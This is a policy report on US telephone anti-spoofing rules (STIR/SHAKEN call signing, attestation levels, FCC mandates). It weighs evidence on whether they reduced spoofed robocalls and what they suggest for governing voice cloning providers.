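# What telephone anti-spoofing rules teach about governing synthetic voice providers

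## What do telephone companies and voice providers have in common?

Caller ID spoofing means displaying a number the caller has no right to use, or otherwise falsifying the displayed number to deceive the person called. Voice cloning means using recordings of a person to produce synthetic speech that sounds like them. Either technique lets a stranger assume an identity the listener trusts, and a fraudster can use both in one call, so that a parent sees their daughter's number and hears an imitation of her voice.

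Since 2021, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) has required US telephone companies to digitally sign calls, vouching for the caller ID number, and it has made them partly responsible for the calls they carry. Companies that sell synthetic or cloned speech (voice providers) now face demands for safeguards of their own. Experience with the telephone rules is useful evidence for anyone designing those safeguards, provided the two industries are alike in the ways that matter.

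### How a call reaches a telephone

Suppose a fraudster wants a woman in Ohio to see her bank's number when her phone rings. The fraudster first needs a telephone company, called the originating provider, to accept the call and put it onto the public network. That company often has no direct connection to the woman's own telephone company, so it passes the call through one or more intermediate companies to the terminating provider, which delivers it to her. If the call comes from abroad, the first US company to receive it is called the gateway provider. *Characterizing Robocalls with Multiple Vantage Points* (Prasad, Nahapetyan and Reaves, 2024) describes the North American network as a federation of more than 1,000 telephone companies, and most calls cross many of them.

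It can be hard to say which company a call starts with. Some companies that sell telephone service own no network equipment. They buy service wholesale and resell it, sometimes through several layers of resellers, so the company that puts a call onto the network may never have dealt with the person calling. The FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026), a notice of proposed rules, suggests a separate name, "initiating provider", for the reseller that deals directly with the caller. It also quotes an example from Numeracle, a company that works on caller identity. A firm sells office software to medical practices and adds a feature that phones patients with appointment reminders, while a partner company routes the calls. Numeracle thought it unclear whether the software firm was an originating provider.

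For most of the telephone's history, no company on this path checked the displayed number. Telephone companies set up an internet call by passing along a short message with a "From" field. *Secure Telephone Identity Problem Statement and Requirements* (Peterson, Schulzrinne and Tschofenig, 2014), a paper for the body that writes internet standards, compares that field to the "From" line of an email, which the sender fills in. Our fraudster types the bank's number there. Each later company learns little beyond the claimed number and which company handed it the call, and the terminating provider displays the number it received. *Robocalls* (Altwlkany, Merćep and colleagues, 2026) points out that SS7, the signaling system engineers designed for the traditional network in the 1970s, also has no built-in check on the calling number.

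This design was reasonable when there were few telephone companies. They knew and trusted one another, and regulators could punish any that lied. Engineers carried the arrangement over to internet calling by adding a field that only trusted companies may fill in. But a company receiving a call could not tell which of the others had filled it in, so the assurance was only as good as the least trustworthy company in the group. Then internet calling made it easy to become a telephone company, including from another country. Industry sources told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of Congress, for its *Fake Caller ID Schemes* (2019), that spoofing had once required physical equipment that could be prohibitively expensive. By 2019, callers could use free software to show one false number or a constantly changing series. Some websites also sold spoofing to customers, who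 entered the number to call and the number to display.

A false number also makes a call hard to trace. Each telephone company's records identify only the previous company in the call's path, so investigators have to follow an illegal call back one company at a time, a process known as traceback. Peterson and colleagues distinguished two reasons for falsifying a number. Some callers want to impersonate someone, as with the Ohio bank. Others want anonymity, so they do not care whose number appears and may switch between numbers at random to avoid being blocked or traced.

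### Robocalls, and why they are cheap

A robocall is a call made with an autodialer or with a prerecorded or artificial voice. Some robocalls are legal and wanted, such as a school's announcement that it is closed for the day. A telemarketer may also use a recorded voice if the person called has agreed in writing.

Changing the displayed number can be legal. A doctor who calls a patient from a mobile phone may show the office number, and a call center may show the number of the company it works for. Agencies call these harmless cases "spoofing" as well, though the word on its own usually means the deceptive kind. Federal law forbids false caller ID when the caller intends to defraud, cause harm or wrongfully obtain anything of value. Legality therefore depends on the caller's purpose, which a telephone company cannot determine from the number. Several of the people GAO interviewed made the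 same point about call signing, which can show that a number is false but not that the caller is dishonest.

Automated calling costs very little. Internet calls can be far cheaper than long-distance service used to be, and an autodialer can quickly work through a list of millions of numbers. Fraudsters pay only for answered calls, as Altwlkany and colleagues note, and a few victims can cover the cost of many failed calls. Americans reported losing $1.1 billion to phone fraud in 2025, with a median loss of $1,835, the highest for any method of contact. Suing callers one at a time has not kept pace. Prasad and colleagues argue that robocalling is so profitable that far more call centers break the law than regulators and state attorneys general have the resources to pursue.

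That imbalance is a large part of the case for putting duties on telephone companies, which are fewer and easier to find. The FCC first tried persuasion. In November 2018 its chairman wrote to the major companies urging them to adopt call signing by the end of 2019. Several upgraded their networks in time, but they exchanged few signed calls with one another. In December 2019, for instance, Comcast could verify only about 14 percent of the calls that reached its residential customers from other companies. That month Congress passed the TRACED Act (Telephone Robocall Abuse Criminal Enforcement and Deterrence Act), which required the FCC to make signing compulsory within 18 months. The FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor; Implementation of TRACED Act* (2020) then set a deadline of 30 June 2021 for originating and terminating providers, but only for the parts of their networks that run on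 internet protocols.

### How a voice clone is made and sold

ElevenLabs, a leading voice provider, explains in its documentation that cloning captures a voice's timbre, cadence, accent and pronunciation and applies them to new text. A voice clone can therefore say things the speaker never said.

Older methods adjusted a speech model to each new speaker. Many current systems are "zero-shot". The developer trains the model once, on an enormous amount of speech, and it can then imitate speakers it was not trained on. The survey *Voice Cloning* (2025) treats this as a fundamentally different approach because the model needs no further training. One example is ZONOS3-Mini, which the San Francisco company Zyphra released in November 2026. Clark, Mejjoute and colleagues trained it on 6.1 million hours of speech (*ZONOS3-Mini Technical Report*, 2026). When a user clones a voice, a small program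 first converts a recording into 192 numbers that describe the speaker. The main model uses those numbers and the text to predict a stream of compact audio codes, which a decoder turns into sound. The user can also give the model the recording itself to imitate, instead of the 192 numbers.

Some voice models need so little audio to clone a voice that an ordinary voicemail greeting would be enough. *Qwen3-TTS Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes cloning from three seconds of speech, and Mistral's *Text to Speech* documentation gives a minimum of two to three seconds for its model. ElevenLabs asks for at least ten seconds and recommends a minute or two. Its "professional" clones need half an hour or more because the company retrains its model on the speaker for those.

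People obtain clones by several routes, and the routes differ in how much the voice provider can see.

- **Hosted services.** The customer uploads a recording to the voice provider's website, types some text and downloads the audio. Consumer Reports' *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* covers products of this kind from Descript, ElevenLabs, Lovo, PlayHT, Resemble AI and Speechify.
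- **Programming interfaces.** The customer's own software sends recordings and text to the voice provider and receives speech automatically. ElevenLabs sells cloning this way and has a usable clone ready in seconds.
- **Resellers.** Another company puts its own interface in front of a voice provider's model. The documentation page *ElevenLabs Voice Cloning*, from 1min.AI, is an example: the user uploads the recording to 1min.AI, and an ElevenLabs model produces the speech.
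- **Voice agents.** These are programs that hold a spoken conversation in real time. Mistral promotes its cloning model for this purpose, with a processing delay of about 90 milliseconds. A voice agent can answer a victim's questions, which a recorded message cannot.
- **Open-weight models.** Anyone can download these and run them without the developer's involvement. The Qwen Team and Zyphra have both released theirs.

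Open-weight voice models used to be clearly worse than hosted services, but the gap is now small. Clark and colleagues compared the open-weight ZONOS3-Mini with commercial systems in four languages, using software that scores how alike two voices are on a scale of 0 to 100. On clean recordings, ZONOS3-Mini scored 83.1, against 82.9 for ElevenLabs v4 and 85.0 for Cartesia's Sonic 3.6. It was weaker on rough, real-world recordings, where a speech recognizer got 5 percent of its words wrong, compared with about 3 percent for the commercial systems. Human listeners might rank the systems differently. ZONOS3-Mini runs in real time on a Pixel 9 phone and starts speaking in under 0.8 seconds.

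### Where the comparison holds

Telephone companies and voice providers both sell strangers the means to present themselves as someone else. Both also earn more when customers use more, since telephone companies have traditionally billed by the call or minute and voice providers commonly bill by the length of the text or audio. A customer running a large fraud can therefore look like a good account, which can make either kind of company less inclined to investigate, even if it intends no harm.

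Telephone companies and voice providers each see only part of what a customer does. The originating telephone company knows which numbers a customer dials, how often, and how long the calls last, but ordinarily does not hear what the caller says. A hosted voice provider has the recording and the text, but usually does not know who will hear the result. A message begging a grandparent for bail money might be a fraud or a scene from an audio drama. The same message sent to four thousand elderly people is plainly a fraud, but the voice provider may see only the message and the telephone company only the four thousand calls. Resellers limit the view further in both industries, since the company supplying the underlying service may know only the reseller.

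### Where it breaks down

A spoofed call has to cross a shared network to reach its victim, and any telephone company on the path can refuse it. Regulators can therefore act through these companies, and the FCC already forbids them to accept calls directly from a company missing from its public register. Cloned audio can arrive in a phone call, but also as a voice message in a chat app or the soundtrack of a video, so no single set of companies stands between the person who makes it and the person who hears it. If the audio was made with an open-weight model, there may be no voice provider involved at all. The telephone rules cover some cloned audio, because the FCC's definition of a robocall includes calls with an artificial voice, but they regulate the call and not how someone made the voice.

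The second difference concerns ownership. Telephone numbers come from a common numbering plan, and telephone companies assign them to customers. It is therefore possible to determine whether a customer may show a given number, even if the originating provider doesn't have that information. The customer may have got the number from a different company, and in 2026 the FCC was still asking whether a database should track who holds each number. Nobody assigns voices, and no register lists whose voice is whose. Software that measures similarity cannot settle who is entitled to a voice. In the full test by Clark and colleagues, covering 55 sets of recordings, clones averaged 81.2 for similarity to the speaker, while genuine recordings of the same people averaged 73.8. Even a perfect match would not show whether the speaker had agreed.

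Most uses of substituted numbers and cloned voices are legitimate. Doctors and call centers have good reasons to change the number they show, and voice cloning saves work in audio editing and narration. Blocking all substituted numbers or synthetic voices would mainly affect these legitimate users, so telephone companies and voice providers have to learn something about the customer, or about the person whose number or voice the customer is using.

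## How does a telephone company sign a call, and what does the signature promise?

Call signing lets the originating provider pass on what it knows about its customer in a form that other telephone companies can check. The system, STIR/SHAKEN, has a two-part name because two sets of designers worked on it. The Secure Telephone Identity Revisited (STIR) working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes internet standards, designed the signed message. Two industry associations, the Alliance for Telecommunications Industry Solutions (ATIS) and the SIP Forum, then wrote SHAKEN, the specification for how telephone companies use STIR.

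### From the call request to the check

Suppose the woman in Ohio gets a call from her pharmacy about a prescription. The call opens with a short message, the call request, which has the pharmacy's number in its "From" field and hers in its "To" field. Under STIR/SHAKEN, the pharmacy's telephone company adds an "Identity" field, which holds a small block of data (the call token) and the web address of a certificate for checking the token.

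Wendt and Barnes (2019), in *Personal Assertion Token (PaSSporT) Extension for Signature-based Handling of Asserted information*, set out what the call token contains:

- the attestation level, which is A, B or C
- the number called
- the time, as a count of seconds since the start of 1970
- the caller's number
- an origin identifier, a long code that tells the signing company where in its own network the call came from

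A short header names the signing method and repeats the certificate's address. Wendt and Barnes (2026) drafted a replacement under the same title. It keeps all five items and corrects a formatting error in the example.

The origin identifier helps with traceback because the signing company can match it to a particular customer or gateway. Wendt and Barnes recommend a fresh identifier for every call, so that only the signing company can tell when two calls came from the same place. Otherwise, anyone receiving the calls could work out which callers shared a service.

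The company signs the call token with a private key, a secret number that only it (or a contractor signing for it) should hold. Software condenses the token into a fixed-length digest and combines the digest with the key to produce the signature. Anyone can use the matching public key in the certificate to confirm that the holder of the private key signed exactly this token. If someone changes one digit of the caller's number, the check fails.

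Every company that handles a call can read its signed token. The signature shows who vouched for the token's contents and that nobody has changed them since. In its 2026 notice, the FCC describes companies as "encrypting" the call information, and its 2020 order uses similar language. This is misleading because encryption would hide the information from anyone without the key. Because the token is readable, Wendt and Barnes expect companies to share it only within a trusted group of networks and to remove it before a call leaves that group.

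When the call arrives, the terminating provider (or a contractor) fetches the certificate, confirms that an approved body issued it, and uses the public key to check the signature. It also compares the two phone numbers and the time in the call token with the call request. Without that comparison, a fraudster could copy a genuine token from one call and attach it to another.

The call request, however, contains nothing to compare with the attestation level or the origin identifier. Wendt and Barnes state that these two items only carry information from the signer. The terminating provider can therefore establish that the pharmacy's telephone company claimed level A, but not that the claim was true.

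FCC rules require terminating providers to verify the signature. Many feed the result into software that decides whether to block a call or label it spam. The designers also hoped that originating providers would build reputations from the calls they signed, and that terminating providers would treat their calls accordingly.

### What levels A, B and C require

A telephone company may give a call level A, or "full," attestation if it meets three conditions. It must be responsible for putting the call onto the internet-protocol network. It must have a direct, authenticated relationship with its customer and be able to identify that customer. And it must have verified the customer's association with the number displayed.

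A company gives a call level B, or "partial", attestation when it put the call onto the network and can identify its customer but has not verified the customer's association with the number. It gives level C, or "gateway", attestation when it has no relationship with the originator of the call. The ATIS standard also permits level C when a company cannot meet the conditions for A or B. Under stricter guidance from the Governance Authority, the industry body that decides who may sign, it is improper for an originating provider to use level C.

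The standard lets each company decide what evidence shows that a customer has a right to use a number, but warns that the company's reputation may depend on how rigorous it is. In 2026 the FCC proposed to limit that discretion. It would accept the company's own record of having assigned the number to the customer. For calls from resellers, it would also accept a "delegate certificate", a credential that a reseller obtains from the company that assigned the number. It would not accept a customer's general promise to use only numbers the customer is entitled to use. The FCC asked for views on a promise that lists the specific numbers.

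The pharmacy's call could receive any of the three levels.

In the simplest arrangement, the pharmacy buys its telephone service and its number from the same company. That company can sign the call at level A because it has identified the pharmacy, has a record of assigning it the number, and puts the call onto the network itself.

Now suppose the pharmacy keeps its number but moves its reminder calls to a cheaper company. The new company has identified the pharmacy as its customer, but a different company assigned the number. The calls get level B unless the new company obtains evidence of the pharmacy's right to use the number. The ATIS standard mentions a business agreement, or evidence that the customer has access to the number, as ways to establish that right.

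Finally, the pharmacy might hire a call center in the Philippines that displays the pharmacy's number as the caller ID. A Philippine telephone company hands the call to a US gateway provider. The gateway provider knows which foreign company sent the call but has no relationship with the call center or the pharmacy, so it signs at level C.

The pharmacy is entitled to its number in all three cases, and the message is the same. The cases differ only in how much the signing company knows. A low attestation level is therefore not evidence of spoofing, and a fraudster who gives a telephone company a real identity and rents a number from it can correctly receive an A.

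Resellers complicate this further, because the "customer" in the standard may be a reseller and not the person calling. Numeracle and two telephone industry associations, USTelecom and CTIA, asked the FCC to define the customer as whoever makes the call. The FCC declined in rules that took effect in September 2025, reasoning that this would depart from a plain reading of the standards and could disrupt arrangements they allow. Its 2026 notice would instead have the company that serves the caller directly choose the level, even if that company owns no network equipment. The originating provider would then sign the call.

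### Who may sign

Anyone can generate a pair of keys, so the terminating provider needs a reason to trust the public key it has fetched. The certificate is meant to provide one. The FCC's 2020 order describes it as stating, in essence, that the telephone company is who it claims to be, that it is allowed to sign calls, and that others can trust its claims about those calls.

The Governance Authority, which ATIS set up with members from across the industry, writes the rules for obtaining and losing the right to sign calls. In May 2019 it chose a company called iconectiv as Policy Administrator, to apply those rules. The Policy Administrator approves the companies that issue certificates, known as certification authorities. There were 11 of them in April 2026. The Policy Administrator also gives each eligible telephone company a provider token, which is separate from the call token that travels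 with each call. The telephone company presents its provider token to a certification authority of its choice and receives a certificate. Certificates expire, so the company has to present the provider token again to renew.

To get a provider token, a telephone company must have:

- a current Form 499-A, the form on which telephone companies report revenue, on file with the FCC
- an Operating Company Number, an identification code that the National Exchange Carrier Association issues
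- a listing in the Robocall Mitigation Database, the FCC's public register of telephone companies, with a certification that it has implemented STIR/SHAKEN or complies with the FCC's requirements for a robocall mitigation program

The company also signs an agreement to follow the standards, including those on attestation levels. The Governance Authority may revoke the provider token if the company breaks the agreement, and the company can appeal to the FCC. No company had appealed by May 2026.

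These conditions are mostly paperwork. They help establish that a telephone company is registered, but the FCC has pointed out that they do not include checking whether it is a legitimate business. They are therefore a much weaker basis for trust than the 2020 description of a certificate implies. In 2020 the FCC chose not to intervene in the Governance Authority's work because it did not yet know what problems would arise. In 2026 it proposed requiring the Authority to collect and verify information on applicants' owners, addresses and past investigations, and to refuse a provider token to any company that the Authority has reasonable grounds to think will break the rules.

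A telephone company can hire a contractor to sign its calls, which may be cheaper, especially for small companies. But this can make it unclear who is responsible for the signature. TransNexus, which sells call-signing software, warned the FCC about companies further along a call's path that use their own certificates to sign other companies' calls and choose the level by their own methods. Illegal calls can then go unnoticed among the signer's other traffic. Since 18 September 2025, a company with a duty to sign has had to choose the level itself and use its own certificate, even if a contractor does the signing.

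### When the duty to sign began

The June 2021 deadline covered only large companies, and the FCC phased in the duty for the others over the next two and a half years.

| Deadline | Companies that had to comply |
|---|---|
| 30 June 2021 | Large originating providers (signing) and large terminating providers (checking) |
| 30 June 2022 | Small companies that offer service only over connections other companies sell |
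| 30 June 2023 | Other small companies; gateway providers, for unsigned calls from abroad that show a US number |
| 31 December 2023 | Intermediate companies, for unsigned calls they receive directly from an originating provider |

A small company here is one with 100,000 or fewer subscriber lines. The FCC originally gave all small companies until June 2023 to start signing calls, because signing was expensive relative to their revenue, few vendors offered them a suitable product, and they served only a small share of subscribers. It then moved the deadline up to June 2022 for those without their own connections, which it considered likely sources of illegal robocalls. Those companies still had a year longer than the largest ones.

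Some companies remain exempt from signing calls. A reseller that controls no network equipment has nowhere to install the signing software, so the wholesaler that puts its calls onto the network must sign them. Non-IP networks, which use older equipment that cannot carry a signature, are also still exempt. So are companies that cannot obtain a provider token, but the FCC now wants to end that exemption. Its staff found 338 filings in the Robocall Mitigation Database that claimed it, 3.2 percent of the total, and concluded that the companies had not adequately explained why. In 272 of those filings, the company's actual reason was that it did not control the necessary equipment, which is a separate exemption.

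### What the signature leaves out

A valid signature shows which company signed the call and what that company claims to know about its customer and the number. The call token has no field for the caller's name, the purpose of the call or anything about the audio. If a fraudster with a properly assigned number plays a cloned voice, the call can pass every check described above without anyone signing anything false.

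According to the IETF's *VESPER Use Cases* (2025), a draft on extending STIR, the existing system mainly authenticates the number or the responsible network company. It does not fully validate the person or business claiming the right to the number, or clearly establish who did that validation and how. These limits would remain even if every telephone company applied the attestation levels correctly, which many do not.

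The limits matter most when the result appears on a telephone. Some terminating providers send a signal for level A to the recipient's handset, which may display it as a green checkmark. Technically, the checkmark means that the originating provider claims to know its customer and to have verified the number, but the person answering might reasonably think the call is safe.

### Adding a verified name

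Branded calling shows the caller's name, and often a logo or the reason for the call, alongside the number. Rich Call Data, an extension of STIR/SHAKEN, is one way to do this. The originating provider puts the caller's name into a signed token, as it does with the number, and can add a link to a logo or website and a virtual business card. The terminating provider checks the signature before showing the name. Other branded calling products use their own methods, or only parts of the Rich Call Data standards.

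In October 2025 the FCC proposed that a terminating provider that signals level A attestation to a customer's handset must also send a verified caller name (Federal Register, 2025). The provider could still choose to send neither. Originating providers that transmit a name would have to take reasonable measures to verify it. The FCC argued that a checkmark alone does little for consumers and may mislead them, while a name helps them decide whether to answer.

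The FCC cited a survey in which 73 percent of consumers said they would answer a call that showed the caller's name. The figure rose only to 76 percent with a logo and 78 percent with a reason for the call as well. TransUnion, which sells branded calling, said customers were up to 105 percent more likely to answer a branded call. These figures suggest that branding would help legitimate businesses reach people, but they do not show that it would reduce fraud. A fraudster with a convincing name would presumably be answered more often too.

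Much would therefore depend on the originating provider, which would verify the caller's name as well as decide the attestation level. ACA International, which represents debt collectors, warned that dishonest originating providers might ignore fake names or agree to include them. The FCC asked whether it should require particular checks, such as government identification for individuals, or let providers rely on customers' contractual promises. It also had to consider callers with good reasons to withhold their names, such as domestic violence shelters. Under the ATIS standard for Rich Call Data, the terminating provider is already supposed to hide the information when the caller has asked for privacy.

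The FCC also asked about two alternatives. One would require companies to implement Rich Call Data for all calls on their internet-protocol networks. The other would change the meaning of level A by making verification of the caller's identity a condition of it. In May 2026 the FCC still described the name requirement as a proposal. Transaction Network Services, which sells call-analysis and branded calling services, had urged the FCC to fix the misuse of level A before using the level to trigger anything else.

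## Did the mandates reduce spoofed robocalls?

Call signing may have reduced spoofing somewhat, but the evidence is indirect. Unsolicited calls and complaints about false caller ID both fell in the years after the first signing deadline, in June 2021. Scam and telemarketing calls then rose in 2025 to their highest monthly average since 2019. These measurements do not separate the effect of call signing from the effects of other changes over the same years.

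### Spoofed calls, illegal robocalls and money lost

Call signing targets spoofed calls, but many judgments of whether the rules worked are based on illegal robocalls or money lost to fraud, which only partly overlap with spoofing. A telemarketer that rents a number and plays a recording to people who never agreed to receive it makes an illegal robocall without spoofing. A fraudster who dials by hand and displays a bank's number is spoofing but not robocalling. Neither call necessarily costs the recipient money.

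The FCC's *Report to Congress on Robocalls* (2025) describes calls that Steve Kramer sent to voters two days before New Hampshire's 2024 Democratic presidential primary. They played a recorded message in an AI imitation of President Biden's voice, urging voters not to vote. The calls displayed the number of a local political operative who had no connection with Kramer, and the recipients had not consented to them. They were therefore both spoofed calls and illegal robocalls, but they would not show up in statistics on fraud losses because the message didn't ask for money.

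None of the commonly cited figures measures spoofed calls directly. Some come from honeypots, which are unused telephone numbers that log incoming calls, and these cover unsolicited calls of every kind. YouMail, which makes a robocall-blocking app, publishes monthly national totals for all robocalls, including legal ones. The US Public Interest Research Group (PIRG) Education Fund, a consumer group, reports a narrower figure for scam and telemarketing calls. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) collects complaints about unwanted calls through its Do Not Call registry, a list of people who have opted out of sales calls, and separately publishes the losses that fraud victims report. The closest measure of spoofed calls is the number of people who complain to the FCC about false caller ID.

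### Fewer unsolicited calls, 2019 to 2024

The longest academic record comes from the Robocall Observatory, a honeypot that Prasad and colleagues used for their 2024 study. It received 10,056,650 calls between 1 April 2019 and 25 May 2024, or about 5,350 a day. It declines some calls, answers others with a recorded "Hello", and records what follows for up to a minute. The researchers compared its data with data from a second honeypot, 13.7 million Do Not Call complaints, a feed of reports about callers posing as the Internal Revenue Service, and 1,353 recordings that the FTC released with its enforcement letters.

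The researchers concluded that robocall volume had fallen by between 25 and 50 percent. A 2020 study by the same group had found that volume was steady, but it covered only 11 months. The decline was slow and uneven. A straight line fitted to the Observatory's monthly counts explained only 23 percent of their variation, and one fitted to daily Do Not Call complaints explained 0.5 percent. The researchers wrote that they could not attribute the decline to any single factor.

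Dividing the Observatory's totals by the number of days gives about 7,200 calls a day up to the end of October 2021, and about 3,450 a day from then until May 2024. That is a steep fall, but it comes from one honeypot, and a change in the number of lines connected to it would also change the count. Only about 3 percent of the caller IDs that reached the second honeypot in early 2024 also reached the Observatory, which shows that each honeypot receives only a small share of robocalls.

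Some of these calls were legal. The Observatory answered 2.3 million of the calls, and only about a quarter contained enough speech to analyze. The recordings included pharmacy notices and school closure announcements as well as scams.

Since 1 November 2021 the Observatory has also logged whether each call arrived with a signature. The second honeypot, a commercial one called RRAPTOR, did the same for the 948,775 calls it received from January to May 2024. RRAPTOR plays prompts to keep the caller talking, and it received far more calls than the Observatory, about 6,700 a day. The table gives the share of unsolicited calls at each attestation level.

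| Attestation level | Observatory, Nov 2021 to May 2024 | Observatory, Jan to May 2024 | RRAPTOR, Jan to May 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30.4% | 51.2% | 44.3% |
| B | 21.6% | about 14% | 12.8% |
| C | 9.5% | about 14% | 24.5% |
| Unsigned | 38.5% | 20.7% | 18.4% |

The last two columns are the ones to compare because they cover the same months. In both, about four in five unsolicited calls in 2024 arrived with a signature, and level A was the most common. Level C was much more common at RRAPTOR. The RRAPTOR data cover less than five months, which is too short to confirm the long decline in volume.

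The Observatory's counts also indicate which calls disappeared. Before 2024 it received about 1,000 A-level calls a day and about 2,600 others. In early 2024 it received about 1,200 A-level calls a day and fewer than 1,200 others. The whole decline came from calls that were unsigned or signed at a lower level. Part of this shift occurred because more telephone companies were signing calls by 2024. But the shift also means that call signing did not push robocallers out of the signed network, where a caller with a properly assigned number can get a genuine A. Prasad and colleagues concluded that the remaining robocallers had adapted to the new system.

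### Complaints about false caller ID

The FCC sorts complaints by the part of the law that the caller allegedly broke. One complaint can count up to three times, because a person may use it to report a spoofed number, a recorded voice and a breach of the Do Not Call rules.

| Year | False caller ID | Recorded voice, autodialer or junk fax | Do Not Call |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 53,763 | 38,657 | 92,043 |
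| 2021 | 57,075 | 46,189 | 97,677 |
| 2022 | 39,744 | 39,436 | 70,753 |
| 2023 | 31,594 | 31,042 | 57,917 |
| 2024 | 29,180 | 33,137 | 73,028 |

Complaints about false caller ID fell by almost half between 2021 and 2024, and the timing is consistent with an effect from call signing. But other kinds of complaint fell almost as fast up to 2023. Do Not Call complaints dropped by 41 percent from 2021 to 2023, compared with 45 percent for false caller ID. Most of the decline in those years therefore came from something that affected unwanted calls generally.

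The 2024 figures are better evidence of an effect on spoofing in particular. Do Not Call complaints rose 26 percent that year and complaints about recorded voices and autodialers rose 7 percent, while complaints about false caller ID fell a further 8 percent. A switch by callers from spoofed numbers to rented ones would produce this pattern. However, the figures cover only one year, and people who complain usually have to guess whether a number was false.

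Complaints had also been falling before the mandate. According to In Compliance Magazine's *FCC Releases Annual Robocall Report*, they peaked at 333,146 in 2018. The FCC's categories add up to 212,400 for 2020. If both totals use the same method, complaints fell by more than a third before any company had to sign a call. The magazine credits the long decline to increased FCC enforcement, but yearly totals cannot establish that.

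### The rise in 2025, and why the totals disagree

The decline did not last. Scam and telemarketing robocalls averaged 2.56 billion a month in 2025, the most since 2019 and about 7.5 a month for each person in the country, according to PIRG figures reproduced by Altwlkany and colleagues. They looked up the average on 11 December, so it cannot cover the whole year. A later PIRG report put the increase over 2024 at 15.6 percent.

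Do Not Call complaints also rose, from 2.12 million in 2023 and 2.09 million in 2024 to more than 2.6 million in 2025. The share about robocalls grew from 53 percent in 2024 to 61 percent in 2025, so robocall complaints rose by roughly 45 percent, from about 1.1 million to 1.6 million.

YouMail's totals, by contrast, show little change in robocall volume, either after the mandate or in 2025. Telecompetitor's *Robocall volume shows little sign of decreasing* reports 52.8 billion robocalls for 2024 and 52.5 billion for 2025, and puts each of the past five years at roughly 50 to 55 billion.

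The two sets of figures are compatible because YouMail counts legal calls. PIRG's monthly average implies about 31 billion scam and telemarketing calls in 2025, some 4 billion more than the year before. If the total stayed level, other robocalls must have fallen by about as much. Elections probably explain some of this drop. YouMail's *U.S. Consumers Received Just Over 4.7 Billion Robocalls in November* (2024) suggests that election calls raised the October and November totals that year. Their absence in 2025 would have hidden part of the rise in scams in the total.

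Total robocall volume is therefore a poor test of the rules, whether it rises or falls. Commsrisk's *November Statistics Confirm Upward Trend for US Robocalls* used a YouMail total of 4.75 billion, then the highest for any month since the mandate, to argue that the situation had steadily worsened under call signing. The total does not support that claim without a breakdown by type of call, because it would also rise if pharmacies sent more reminders. Prasad and colleagues add that companies produce industry figures with proprietary methods that outsiders cannot check.

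The latest 12-month total is lower again. YouMail's *U.S. Consumers Received Just Over 4.25 Billion Robocalls in June* (2026) puts it at 48.7 billion, the lowest since November 2022, although June was the busiest month since July 2025. Scam and telemarketing calls seem to have eased too. Telecompetitor's *Robocalls increase, reversing trend* classes 56 percent of November 2025's 3.8 billion robocalls as unwanted, or about 2.1 billion. Its *Robocalls drop month over month and year over year in January* counts nearly 2.2 billion telemarketing and scam calls for January 2026. Both figures are well below the 2025 monthly average of 2.56 billion, so the worst of that year probably came before the autumn.

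News reports using different measures still give opposite impressions of the trend. In October 2026, KSL's *Utah spam call complaints surge after years of declines* reported that national Do Not Call complaints rose by about 26 percent in 2025. WJR's *Despite Crackdown, Robocalls Remain Consistent*, published the same month, described unwanted calls as declining five years after the crackdown. Both can be true, since the first covers complaints in 2025 and the second covers calls over a longer period.

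### Money lost

Fraud losses have not followed call volume. Prasad and colleagues noted that the losses victims reported to the FTC rose from 2022 to 2023, while the Observatory received fewer calls. In the FTC figures that Altwlkany and colleagues cite, the median loss to phone fraud was $1,400 in 2022 and about 31 percent higher in 2025, though the 2025 figures cover only part of the year.

Losses measure the harm that matters most, but they are an imprecise way to judge call signing. They include money lost to live callers and to callers who used their own numbers. A few very large thefts can move the total, and many victims never report their losses. A fraudster can also make fewer calls and earn more from each one, in which case a fall in call volume would not help victims.

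Some widely quoted totals are broader still. Megaw (2026), in *Oregon Pushes Robocall Crackdown After Americans Got 29.6 Billion Scam Calls*, reports 29.6 billion scam robocalls and texts in 2025 and losses of $2 billion. These figures accompanied a campaign by state attorneys general for stricter FCC rules. They combine calls with texts, so they can't be used to track calls alone. The FBI's total of $20.9 billion for 2025 covers online crime of all kinds.

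### US numbers compared with the rest of the world

The honeypot study by Altwlkany and colleagues found that Americans receive far more robocalls than people in countries without call signing, the opposite of what one might expect if signing worked well. The researchers work for Infobip, a communications company, which supplied the telephone numbers. On average the honeypot held about 12,000 US numbers and 102,000 from other countries. It ran from 6 June 2025 to 14 February 2026, with one break from July to mid-September and a ten-day break in late November.

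For most of the analysis, the honeypot rejected each call and logged the time, the caller ID and the number dialed. The researchers discarded any caller ID that appeared only once, since it might belong to someone who had misdialed. That left 8.7 million calls, 95 percent of them to US numbers. These calls averaged 692.6 per US number and 4.25 per number elsewhere, a ratio of about 160 to 1.

The comparison between US and foreign numbers depends heavily on which numbers are counted. Among numbers that received any calls, the average was 34.6 calls in the United States and 44.8 elsewhere. The ratio of 160 to 1 comes from dividing calls by all the numbers the honeypot held at a time, including those that received none. The researchers reasonably prefer this method because calls reached only 9,656 foreign numbers, less than a tenth of those available. But the ratio applies to this particular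 stock of numbers. The honeypot held only about 12,000 US numbers at a time, yet calls reached 240,163 different ones over the whole period, so the US stock must have turned over many times. Recycled numbers can also attract calls meant for a previous owner, which may have inflated the US count.

Even with a smaller gap, the study could not show whether US rules worked. It began four years after the first deadline, so it has no earlier US figures for comparison. The United States adopted its rules because it already had a severe robocall problem, so a high count in 2025 could mean that the rules failed or that they prevented something worse. Canada would make a better comparison, since it required the same signing system from 30 November 2021, but the study pools all foreign numbers in its count per number. The researchers state that call signing has "frankly, not been effective", but they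 base that on the work of Prasad and colleagues, not on their own honeypot.

The study is also weak evidence about spoofing. In 90 percent of the calls, the displayed number came from the same country as the number called. Altwlkany and colleagues see this as strong evidence that robocallers falsify local numbers to get more answers, but domestic callers using their own numbers would produce the same pattern, and so would foreign callers who had rented local ones.

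Robocallers may learn to avoid honeypots, which could account for part of the decline the Observatory recorded. The researchers found by accident that calls to the Infobip honeypot fell sharply, sometimes to a tenth of their previous level, during periods when it answered and warned callers that it was recording. They suspect that robocallers use software to detect answering machines and then avoid those numbers and neighboring ones. Complaints to the FCC also fell, so this probably doesn't explain the whole decline.

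### Other explanations for the decline

Pandemic lockdowns may have closed call centers in 2020, while people stuck at home may have answered more robocalls and complained about them more. If 2021 was an unusually bad year, some of the later improvement was a return to normal. The Observatory's records begin in April 2019, nearly a year before the pandemic, but Prasad and colleagues did not test for its effect.

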